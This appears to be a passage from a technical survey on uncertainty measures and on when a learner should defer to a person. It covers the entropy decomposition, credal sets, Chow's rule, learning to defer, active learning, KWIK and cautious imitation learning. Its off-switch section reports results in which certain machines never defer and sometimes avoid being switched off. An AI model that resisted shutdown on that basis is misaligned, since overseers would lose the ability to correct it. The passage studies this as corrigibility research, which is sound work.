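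Photographs don't repeat in this way, so the prior has to determine which photographs' labels give information about one another. With the four tank hypotheses, the label of one sunny American tank determines the label of every other sunny American tank. With a uniform prior over all possible functions, each unseen photograph has 1 bit of mutual information with the hypothesis, but the learner can't use its label to predict any other photograph's label. The same is true when someone rewrites pure noise as a mixture of deterministic functions.

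How much of the noise seems irreducible also depends on the choice of inputs. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Houses with the same price and area often have different outcomes, and data on more sales would not change this. Adding the location can explain much of the difference. Unlike the rewriting of coins, this improves the predictions, so "irreducible" noise may only be irreducible for a learner limited to those two inputs. A person who reviews the case may know the street and so be able to make a better prediction.

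### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the entropy split but deny that its terms measure what people take them to measure. One property they say a good measure should have is that epistemic uncertainty is greatest when the learner knows nothing, which they represent by a uniform distribution over the probability of heads. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits (last row of the table above). It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner knows that the coin always lands the same way but not which way. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

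The numbers are right, but they follow from the uniform distribution. A learner with this distribution gives a 50% chance that the probability of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75, a range in which the toss would be quite uncertain even to someone who knew the coin perfectly. A measure of conflict is arguably the right one for flagging. The objection is stronger against the uniform distribution itself, which may be a poor way to represent knowing nothing.

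They also require epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if the whole distribution shifts sideways without changing shape. Mutual information violates this. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85, and report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Working out the integrals gives about 0.039 and 0.043, so there is still a violation, but it is much smaller in this example. Toure and Stephens defend this behavior. If two hypotheses give a rare disease probabilities of 0.001 and 0.019, they differ by a factor of 19, which matters more than the difference between 0.491 and 0.509. The variance is the same for both pairs, but the mutual information is about 30 times larger for the rare disease.

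Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when the posterior spreads out around the same mean, and Toure and Stephens repeat this. The claim can't be right, because entropy is concave. Spreading the hypotheses around a fixed mean always lowers the expected entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged, so mutual information, which is the difference between them, must rise. In the example Wimmer and colleagues give, the mean moves from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the claim.

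Their most serious criticism is that the aleatoric term, the expected entropy, is only an estimate of the real noise. It averages over the learner's current beliefs, so it is a poor estimate when the learner knows little. With a uniform distribution over the coin's bias, the expected entropy is 0.72 bits, but the real noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. In experiments with image classifiers, Wimmer and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. More examples can't change how noisy the labels are, yet the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of the four setups. The aleatoric term therefore includes some ignorance, and a reviewer who dismissed cases because they looked "merely noisy" would miss that ignorance.

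They expected both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates to rise when they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels or smaller. The aleatoric estimate did rise, but in most setups the epistemic estimate stayed very low even though accuracy collapsed. This is less worrying, because a classifier trained on many blurred images may have learned that blurred images are ambiguous.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that such measures need no list of required properties, because they follow from the choice of loss. They let each hypothesis generate answers and score the true probabilities on them. With logarithmic loss, the expected score is the sum of three terms:

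expected loss = D(p̄ ‖ truth) + mutual information + expected entropy

D(p̄ ‖ truth) is the divergence of the averaged prediction from the true probabilities. Other losses give other measures from the literature in the same way, so an entropy-based score and a variance-based score can disagree without contradicting each other. However, the result depends on scoring in this direction. In the usual direction, where outcomes come from the world and the learner's predictions are scored against them, the last term is the real noise instead of the expected entropy. So the derivation explains where the standard formulas come from, but it doesn't show that anyone has to use them.

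Mutual information and expected entropy don't measure how far the learner's prediction is from the truth. If every hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5 but the true probability is 0.9, the mutual information is 0 and the expected entropy is 1 bit, while the divergence of the prediction from the true distribution is 0.74 bits. The learner can calculate the first two from its own hypotheses, but it would need to know the true probability to calculate the divergence.

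### Epistemic does not mean reducible

Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal (2017) defined epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and many later papers treat "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. Bickford Smith and colleagues object that mutual information only estimates how much the entropy will fall in the long run, and they show that the estimate can be far off. Suppose a learner has a uniform distribution over a coin's bias, which gives 0.28 bits of mutual information. In the long run, observing tosses will not reduce the entropy of the next toss at all if the coin is fair, but will reduce it by a full bit if the coin has two heads. The 0.28 bits is an average over all the coins the learner considers possible, so its accuracy depends on the learner's prior.

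Bickford Smith and colleagues find the same kind of confusion over the word "aleatoric". Researchers use it for the randomness of the process that produced the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, and the learner's expected entropy, which can all differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues would prefer to drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and say directly which decision, loss and future data a claim is about.

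Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts the usual definition, which is uncertainty that more training data would reduce. In his example, there are two kinds of input and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from the first kind of input, where the labels are fair coin tosses independent of the hidden bit. The learner has to predict the label for the second kind, where the label equals the hidden bit. The mutual information is 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure. None of it is epistemic by the usual definition, because more training data would not reduce it, although a single label from the second kind of input would remove it completely.

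The tank photographs have the same structure, since a million more from the same two days would leave the prediction for an American tank in sunshine just as uncertain. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data from the same source would remove and the part that only data from a different source can remove. In practice, the boundary between them isn't sharp. If a small fraction of the training data comes from the missing kind of input, more data eventually removes the uncertainty, but the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

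More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that an observation reduces it by the information the observation carries about the hidden variable, minus the information it would still carry if the learner already knew the answer it wants to predict. When the training data can't reveal the hidden variable, the first term is zero, so more data can only raise the uncertainty or leave it unchanged. In a Gaussian process experiment with two hypotheses that differed only outside the training range, the mutual information at a point just beyond that range rose by about a quarter as the training set grew from 2 points to 32.

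In a simpler example, a sensor reports only whether two independent fair coins match. Knowing the first coin doesn't help predict the second until the sensor reports, after which the first determines the second. If the first coin is the hidden variable and the second is the answer, the report turns 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty into 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, while the total uncertainty about the answer stays at 1 bit.

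Young accepts that most researchers, if asked, would say that "reducible" was only ever supposed to mean reducible by some data or other. But he points out that they often build systems around the narrower meaning, for example by collecting more of the same data when epistemic uncertainty is high. His result is much less of a problem for handing flagged cases to a person, because the person labels the doubtful input itself, which is just the kind of evidence the training data lacked.

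### Sets of distributions

Wimmer and colleagues suggest that ordinary probability may be the wrong way to represent ignorance. A learner that knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does one that knows the coin is fair. A distribution over hypotheses distinguishes them, but it has to assign weights to the hypotheses, and someone who knows nothing has no basis for any particular weights. The alternative is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that are all considered possible but are not weighted. The set is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. For a yes-or-no answer, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. The fair coin has the interval from 0.5 to 0.5, the trick coin has 0.01 to 0.99, and complete ignorance has 0 to 1. The width of the interval is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

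Without the weights, a hypothesis with a posterior of one in a million widens the interval as much as one with a posterior of a half, so absurd hypotheses have to be kept out of the set. If the set starts with every possible prior over the coin's bias, the interval still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of heads, because for any record of tosses some prior favors tails strongly enough to keep predicting them. A credal learner therefore also needs starting assumptions, which it makes by choosing which distributions to admit.

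In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using the same predictions. They took 4 to 10 predictions for each image from one neural network or group of networks. For the distribution-based version they weighted these predictions equally, and for the credal version they used the lowest and highest probability of each class as the limits of an interval. They calculated three uncertainty scores from each version, using six kinds of model with ten training runs each.

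In one type of test, the system rejected the images with the highest uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different rejection rates. In the other, the system had to give images from a foreign collection higher uncertainty than familiar ones, where chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the averages for models trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images:

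| Representation | Uncertainty score | Accuracy after rejection | Detecting foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Distribution | Variance of each class's probability | 0.982 | 0.769 |
| Distribution | Distance of the predictions from their best center | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Credal set | Generalized Hartley measure | 0.982 | 0.830 |
| Credal set | Largest gap between upper and lower probability | 0.982 | 0.804 |
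| Credal set | Highest minus lowest entropy in the set | 0.976 | 0.780 |

The generalized Hartley measure extends a count of the answers that remain possible, and for yes-or-no answers it equals the width of the interval. It was the best score for detecting foreign images on all four pairs of collections. In the rejection tests, the distance-based score for distributions ranked highest, although the differences in accuracy were tiny. Neither representation was better throughout, and the choice of score within a representation often mattered more than the choice between representations. The entropy difference does badly partly because it treats the intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 as equally uncertain. A practical drawback of the Hartley measure is that it requires a calculation over every subset of the classes, and 20 classes have about a million subsets.

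These results don't settle the philosophical argument, because the experiment did not test learners that reason with credal sets from the start. Both versions started from the same few predictions and differed only in how they summarized the disagreement among them. The experiment suggests that mutual information is a rather weak way to summarize a handful of neural-network predictions.

### Which measures can flag an unsettled input

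If every input has a definite right answer and all the hypotheses are deterministic, as with the tanks, the total entropy equals the mutual information, so the learner doesn't need to split it. The split matters when outcomes are noisy, because a learner that flagged high total entropy would then send every toss of the fair coin to a person.

For noisy outcomes, mutual information, the variance of the hypotheses' means and the width of a credal interval can all identify inputs where the data have not settled what to predict. This works only if each hypothesis is a general rule that further labels could support or contradict, with noise that is independent from case to case. Otherwise the flag may reflect only how someone wrote down the hypotheses. The hypotheses must also include one close to the truth, with enough weight, or a place in the credal set, to affect the score. A low score shows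 that the hypotheses agree, but they can all be wrong.

The learner also has to keep the hypotheses separate. Young trained small networks in groups of eight on a noisy version of his example, where the correct mutual information was 0.53 bits. The single prediction that minimizes the training loss is the average of the two hypotheses, 0.5, and with enough training every network learned to output it. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits. The networks' predictions were correct, but they no longer distinguished a trick coin from a fair one.

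## When to ask a person

Whether a learner needs to tell a trick coin from a fair one depends on what it does with its prediction. If it can hand the case to a person, it has to weigh the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and asking costs c and always produces the right answer. A learner that answers alone does best with its most probable answer, and it expects to lose 1 minus that answer's probability. It should therefore ask when:

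1 − max p̄(y) > c

This is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow analyzed in 1970. With two possible answers, the learner says "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, says "no" if it is below c, and otherwise asks. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The learner then says "yes" at any probability above 0.8, so it doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If c is above 0.5, the learner never asks, because even a blind guess is wrong only half the time.

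The learner in the tank example gave the sunny American tank a 0.6 probability of being Soviet, so guessing has an expected loss of 0.4. After the learner receives the label "US", guessing about a cloudy Soviet tank has an expected loss of 0.25. If asking a person counts as a loss of 0.3, the learner should ask about the first photograph and guess on the second. The loss from asking may depend on the input, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. For example, asking at three in the morning may count as a larger loss than asking at noon.

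### When mistakes have different costs

A learner can be 98% sure that an action is safe and still have good reason to ask a person. Suppose its posterior assigns a 98% probability to the action doing no harm and a 2% probability to it causing a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting is 2, so asking is better if it causes a loss of only 1. With these losses, the learner should act without asking only if the probability of harm is below 1%.

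When both kinds of mistake are harmful, each needs its own threshold. Suppose a system screens scans for tumors, and the loss is 100 for a missed tumor, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for asking a doctor. If p is the probability of a tumor, "no tumor" has an expected loss of 100p and "tumor" has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). Asking has a lower expected loss than either answer when p is between 0.01 and 0.8. The system should therefore refer a scan with a tumor probability of 0.02 but not one with a probability of 0.9. Ranking scans by entropy would reverse that priority, because the first has an entropy of 0.14 bits and the second 0.47 bits.

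Whether a learner should ask a person can therefore depend on improbable hypotheses, which a small sample can easily miss. If the learner represents its posterior by ten hypotheses drawn at random from it, there is an 82% chance that none of them comes from the 2% of the posterior that predicts the loss.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves a weaker guarantee for *calibrated* predictors, meaning that, for example, the answer is "yes" in 30% of the cases to which they give a probability of 30%. Treating such predictions as the true probabilities leads to the best decisions possible from the predictions alone. But those decisions can still be poor. If one scan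 in 200 shows a tumor, a system that gives every scan a probability of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated. With the costs above, it never asks a doctor and misses every tumor.

### Why should disagreement matter?

Chow's rule uses only the averaged prediction. The same is true of any rule that minimizes expected loss in a single decision. If L(a, y) is the loss from action a when the answer is y, then:

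Σ w(h) Σ p(y | h) L(a, y) = Σ p̄(y) L(a, y)

The left side averages the expected loss over the hypotheses, and the right side calculates it from the averaged prediction. Simeone shows that a learner that minimizes expected loss needs only the averaged prediction from the posterior, if its hypotheses and prior are valid. A single bet on the trick coin is as good as a single bet on the fair one. A 2% risk of losing 100 is equally bad whether hypotheses with 2% of the posterior probability predict a certain loss or every hypothesis predicts a 2% chance of an accident. It is therefore puzzling that disagreement between hypotheses should be a reason to ask a person.

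A label can also settle later cases. Suppose asking a question adds a loss of 2 and the learner has one photograph of an American tank in sunshine to classify. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.4, so asking isn't worthwhile. With ten such photographs, guessing has an expected loss of 4, while a single label settles all ten for a loss of 2. If the 0.6 probability came from independent noise in each photograph's label, one answer would reduce the expected loss by only 0.4, however many photographs were waiting.

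The label also helps with other kinds of photograph. Before asking any questions, the learner gives a cloudy Soviet tank a 0.4 probability of being "Soviet", so it answers "US" with an expected loss of 0.4. If the label for the sunny American tank is "US" (probability 0.4), the expected loss on the cloudy tank falls to 0.25. If the label is "Soviet", the loss falls to about 0.17. The weighted average is 0.2, so one label for a sunny American tank halves the expected loss on every cloudy Soviet tank.

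An answer's *value of information* is the expected reduction in loss from having it, a concept that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed in 1961. If the answer is free, this value is never negative by the learner's own probabilities, since the learner can always ignore the answer. According to Heiss and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty helps to choose which labels to collect, while total uncertainty matters for the prediction itself.

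Disagreement can matter in a single decision too, because it affects how much a person can help. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that the person is always right. Suppose the person can recognize coins but hasn't seen how the toss landed. The learner has a 50% chance of a wrong call with either coin. The person can do no better with the fair coin, but with the trick coin they can tell which coin it is and reduce the chance of a wrong call to 1%. Mutual information measures, in bits, the expected benefit of asking someone who knows the right hypothesis and nothing more. Someone who has seen the toss can help equally with either coin.

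Another answer is that the posterior may be wrong. If every hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5, changing their weights leaves the average at 0.5. With the two trick coins, the average can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99 depending on the weights, so an error in the prior matters much more. I find this the weakest of the three answers for a learner that minimizes expected loss. Such a learner can also put probabilities on the possible priors and average over them, which gives a single prediction again. The answer is stronger for someone who doubts that any such average is reliable, or who uses a worst-case rule over the hypotheses.

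### Comparing the learner with the person

*Learning to defer* drops the assumption that the person is always right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on examples that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. The system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. If all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when:

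P(expert is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

If asking adds c to the loss, the expert's advantage has to be at least c to justify asking. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring always has the same total loss.

High uncertainty is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to justify asking. A learner with only a 60% chance of being right should still answer if the expert has a 55% chance. A learner with a 95% chance of being right should defer to an expert with a 99.5% chance if the penalty for asking is less than 0.045.

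Mozannar and Sontag show that when a classifier is limited, it can be better to train it together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. A straight boundary works well for the smaller group but can't separate the classes in the larger one, where the expert is perfect. If the classifier is trained first and its accuracy is then compared with a separate estimate of the expert's, it is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. Training it with the rejector can fit it to the smaller group and send the larger one to the expert.

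Their training method treats "defer" as one more answer. For each example, it rewards the system for giving the right answer a high probability, and also for giving "defer" a high probability if the expert was right. At the optimum, the output for each ordinary answer is P(y | x) divided by 1 + P(expert is right | x), and the output for "defer" is P(expert is right | x) divided by the same number. If there are two possible answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right 90% of the time, the outputs are about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest output, so the system asks the expert.

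A rejector can make the same mistake as a classifier. If all its training photographs come from the army's two days, it has no data on how well the expert does on sunny photographs of American tanks, and several rules about when to defer will fit the training data equally well. A learner that keeps its posterior can detect that plausible hypotheses disagree on those photographs, but deferring also requires some reason to believe that the expert would do better.

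Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, ask how a person could do better than an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of each answer given the inputs. The person must have information that the predictor lacks. Without it, a person can easily do worse. Suppose both know only that "yes" has a probability of 0.7. The predictor always predicts "yes" and is right 70% of the time. A person who says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise is right only 58% of the time.

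The person's extra information also makes it harder to decide when to ask. A doctor might be right about 99% of the patients she has treated for years and 61% of the rest. If the two groups are equally large and the records don't show which patients are in which, the system can use only her average accuracy of 80%. A model that is right 85% of the time in both groups will then never defer to her, even though sending her the patients she knows would raise overall accuracy to 92%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector, which decides when to defer, has to be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person or the model is more accurate. They conclude that this becomes unattainable when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. Letting the doctor claim cases herself would avoid the problem in this example, but it would take up more of her time.

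People can often review only a limited number of cases. A natural approach is to send them the cases where they improve most on the model until the limit is reached. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows that finding the best rule under such a limit is NP-hard if the rule must either always or never defer a given kind of input. This means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. The problem resembles packing a knapsack, because a common kind of input may include more cases than people have time left to review. Deferring at random removes this obstacle by letting the system send only some of those cases. If reviewers have time for 10% of all cases and the most valuable kind makes up 15%, the system can defer a random two thirds of that kind.

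### Choosing a question

A referred case has already arrived, and someone has to decide it. In *active learning*, the learner instead chooses inputs for a person to label so that it can learn from them, and those inputs may never need a decision. It might be worth staging a photograph of an American tank in sunshine for active learning. Referral can make sense even when the answer won't help with later cases. If 100 depends on calling a fair coin toss and someone can see how the coin landed, it is sensible to ask them, although their answer won't help with the next toss.

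In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee*. The learner draws a few hypotheses at random from those that fit the data and asks about an input on which they disagree. One problem they studied was a guessing game in which the answer is "high" above some unknown threshold and "low" below it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, ten questions that each halve the remaining interval locate it to within about 0.001. With random examples, the learner needs about 2,000 to get an interval that narrow on average. A committee's error also falls exponentially with the number of questions, although its questions don't halve the interval exactly.

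When answers are noisy, a learner can instead choose the input with the highest mutual information between answer and hypothesis. This avoids wasting questions on inputs whose answers are pure chance, like the toss of a fair coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that selecting by mutual information worked better than selecting by entropy in their active-learning experiments, even though mutual information was often the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. They argue that because active learning usually collects only a few labels, what matters is how much the next label reveals about the model's parameters.

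Some of those parameters may be irrelevant to the predictions we need, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend choosing labels for what they reveal about those predictions. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) goes further and calculates the posterior probability that each decision is the best one. For example, if the hypotheses disagree only on whether a free treatment shortens an illness by one day or twenty, the learner doesn't need a label to decide whether to give the treatment.

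One objection is that a learner may ask many informative questions about the wrong concept. Suppose the user wants it to recognize photographs of tanks, but it has inferred that the concept is brightness. It shows the user pictures of intermediate brightness to find the exact boundary. The user doesn't know why these pictures have appeared, sees nothing in them that looks like a tank, and says "no" to each. The learner infers that only very bright pictures count, so its questions have narrowed down the boundary without correcting the concept.

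A learner that chooses questions by mutual information can start by refining the wrong concept, even when the right one is among its hypotheses. Suppose the learner gives brightness a probability of 0.9, with an unknown threshold, and tank type a probability of 0.1. Asking about an American tank in full sun would separate the two concepts, but it yields only 0.47 bits, because the learner is fairly sure the label will be "Soviet". Asking about an American tank at a brightness that half of the possible thresholds would count as sunny yields 0.99 bits, so the learner asks about the brightness threshold first.

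In this example, the mistake corrects itself. Each "US" answer rules out half of the remaining brightness hypotheses but not tank type. After three such answers, the full-sun photograph becomes the most informative one to ask about. If tank type had started with a probability of one in a thousand, this would take nine answers. If it were missing from the hypothesis class, this would never happen. A person in the learner's place would probably ask, "Do you mean tanks or sunny days?" and settle the matter in one question. To do the same, the learner has to be able to describe its hypotheses in words, or at least construct an example on which the main concepts differ.

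### Machines that are uncertain about what people want

Besides supplying labels, a person can decide whether a machine may carry out an action. The uncertainty is then about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

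Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. These are the robot's expected payoffs for some invented beliefs and error rates, where an error means allowing a bad action or stopping a good one:

| Robot's belief about the action | Person's error rate | Act | Do nothing | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
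| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 45% | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Certainly +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certainly +10 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

A robot that is certain of a person's preferences gains nothing by deferring to them, and does worse if they sometimes make mistakes. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, and acting looks better than doing nothing, the robot should defer only if the person's error rate is below the probability that the action is bad. This is the learning-to-defer rule again. Worryingly, a robot that learns well enough to be 99% sure that the action is good no longer defers to someone who errs 2% of the time.

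Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a version in which the machine learns the person's preferences from data. The person reports which option they prefer in each of a series of pairs, with random errors that are most common when the two options have similar utilities. The machine starts with a Gaussian process prior over the person's utility function, updates it on these reports, and then compares a new action with the status quo. Both sides know the prior and the amount of noise, and the machine's only goal is the person's utility.

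Under these assumptions, deferring to a person who makes errors is never optimal for a machine without uncertainty. If the person makes no errors, deferring ties with the machine's best alternative, but if sending messages reduces the payoff, the machine never defers to anyone. The proof only requires the machine's posterior to be a single point, so the same holds for a machine that is certain but mistaken. An uncertain machine always has reason to defer to an error-free person if sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff. With an error-prone person, it has to compare the expected payoffs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper with the same central result, leaves open whether one could design priors that favor deferring.

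Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and compared the decisions of four machines that each represented the posterior differently. One kept only the most probable utility function, which they liken to training an ordinary neural network with regularization. Two used Gaussian approximations (the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation), and the fourth sampled from the exact, skewed posterior.

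The machine that kept a single function never deferred, as the theorem implies. The other three all deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions, with the skewed posterior closest to the optimum. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is better to be approximately Bayesian than to ignore uncertainty. The similarity among the three that deferred is the more informative result, because it suggests that an approximation that takes little compute may be good enough, at least with 30 preferences and utilities that come from a Gaussian process.

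In this model, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a machine to defer to an error-prone person. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person has all the information the machine has. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off, because it may have information that makes the action worthwhile. Limited communication between the two can make the machine defer less.

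## Acting only where the plausible hypotheses agree

The decision rules so far compare expected losses, so they work only as well as the probabilities and losses they use. A more cautious learner acts only when every hypothesis that could still be true gives the same answer, and otherwise asks a person. It asks more questions, but in some settings its designers can prove that it will avoid serious mistakes and that its questions will stop or become rare. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of roughly this kind. The proofs below all assume realizability, meaning that the true function is in the hypothesis class. The next section drops that assumption.

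### Learning without mistakes

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) named their framework KWIK after their paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*. The environment picks a true function from the hypothesis class and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know". It sees the label, which may be noisy, only when it outputs "I don't know".

Every answer has to be within ε of the truth, and a single worse answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ, and there must be a limit on how often it outputs "I don't know". Both requirements apply even if the environment chooses the function and the inputs as unhelpfully as possible. This matters because a learner's decisions often affect which inputs it meets later. A robot that turns left sees different things from one that turns right, so a guarantee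 for inputs from one fixed source would not cover the robot.

Suppose the class has N hypotheses, including the true function, each gives definite answers, and the labels are exact. The learner keeps a version space and computes each remaining hypothesis's prediction for the new input. If the predictions all agree, the learner gives that answer, which must be right because the true function is in the version space. If they disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know", sees the label, and removes every hypothesis that predicted incorrectly. Each disagreement removes at least one hypothesis and never the true function, so the learner can output "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

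With the four tank hypotheses the limit is three, and the learner needed only two questions because the first label removed two hypotheses. Some hypothesis classes need all N − 1 questions. Suppose one of 1,000 codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict whether each code it sees will work. If the environment presents the wrong codes first, each label removes only one hypothesis, and the learner outputs "I don't know" 999 times. A learner allowed one mistake would predict "no" until a code worked.

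A narrow hypothesis class can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner therefore needs at most 379 labels to predict every fight.

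The approach also works for some infinite classes. Suppose each input is a point on a map and the answer is its distance from a hidden point. The first label narrows the hidden point to a circle, and the second usually leaves two candidates, where the two circles cross. The learner doesn't know which candidate is right, but it can already answer for any point on the straight line through the first two inputs, because the candidates are equally far from every point on that line. A third label, from a point off the line, shows which candidate is right.

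Li and colleagues give an example with linear functions in which a learner that keeps only its best-fitting rule gets stuck. An agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three routes, and the cost of each segment is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The agent takes the middle route, at a total cost of 13, and fits weights that match the observed costs exactly but give a predicted cost of 14 for each of the other routes. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top route actually costs 12.

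A KWIK learner checks which costs follow from the ones it has seen. Whatever the weights are, the cost of a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must equal the cost of one with (1, 1, 1) minus the cost of one with (1, 0, 0). The top route includes a stretch with features (0, 0, 1), whose cost doesn't follow from the others, so the agent has a reason to try it. With d features, the learner can encounter at most d such unknown costs before it can work out every cost.

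When labels are noisy, the learner must ask more questions, because one label can no longer eliminate a hypothesis. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the standard bound requires 738 tosses, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. If two hypotheses' probabilities for an input differ by no more than ε, the learner answers with the midpoint. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and adds each hypothesis's squared error on the label to that hypothesis's running total. After enough disagreements, the hypothesis with the larger total is almost certainly the wrong one. For larger classes, the learner compares the hypotheses in pairs.

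| Hypothesis class | Labels | Limit on "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| N functions | Exact | N − 1 |
| Distance from a hidden point on a plane | Exact | 3 |
| Linear functions of d variables | Exact | d |
| One coin of unknown bias | Noisy | (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) |
| N functions that give probabilities | Noisy | Of order (N/ε²) ln(N/δ) |
| Linear functions of d variables | Noisy | Of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms |

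None of these limits uses a prior, so the limit for a finite class grows with the number of hypotheses, even if most of them are implausible.

### Asking with the leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses a posterior to decide which hypotheses to take seriously. The learner imitates a person, called the demonstrator, by trying to choose actions with the same probabilities as the person would. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability for every action, based on everything that has happened so far. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so a single mistake can change everything that follows.

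At each step, the imitator ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the model of rank n if:

w_n ≥ α × (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Here w_n is that model's posterior probability, and α is a cut-off the designer chooses. A lower cut-off keeps more models. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns it, and takes the action with that probability. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose, and then updates its posterior.

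Suppose the imitator has kept two models and there are two possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. The lowest probability is 0.5 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, so the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. If both models gave 0.5 and 0.5, it would never ask, even though it couldn't predict the demonstrator's choice. If one model gave the first action a probability of 1 and the other gave the second action a probability of 1, it would always ask. The probability of asking therefore depends on epistemic uncertainty, not on randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

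As long as the true model is among the kept ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator may also choose that action when asked, so if the imitator asks with probability θ, the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be under the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. If θ = 0.2 at each of ten steps, the factor is at most 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, so an event that the demonstrator would cause with probability one in a million has a probability of at most about six in a million. The factor keeps growing while the imitator keeps asking, so a good guarantee also needs a limit on θ.

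Write w for the prior probability of the true model and A for the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

probability that the true model is always among the kept ones ≥ 1 − α/w

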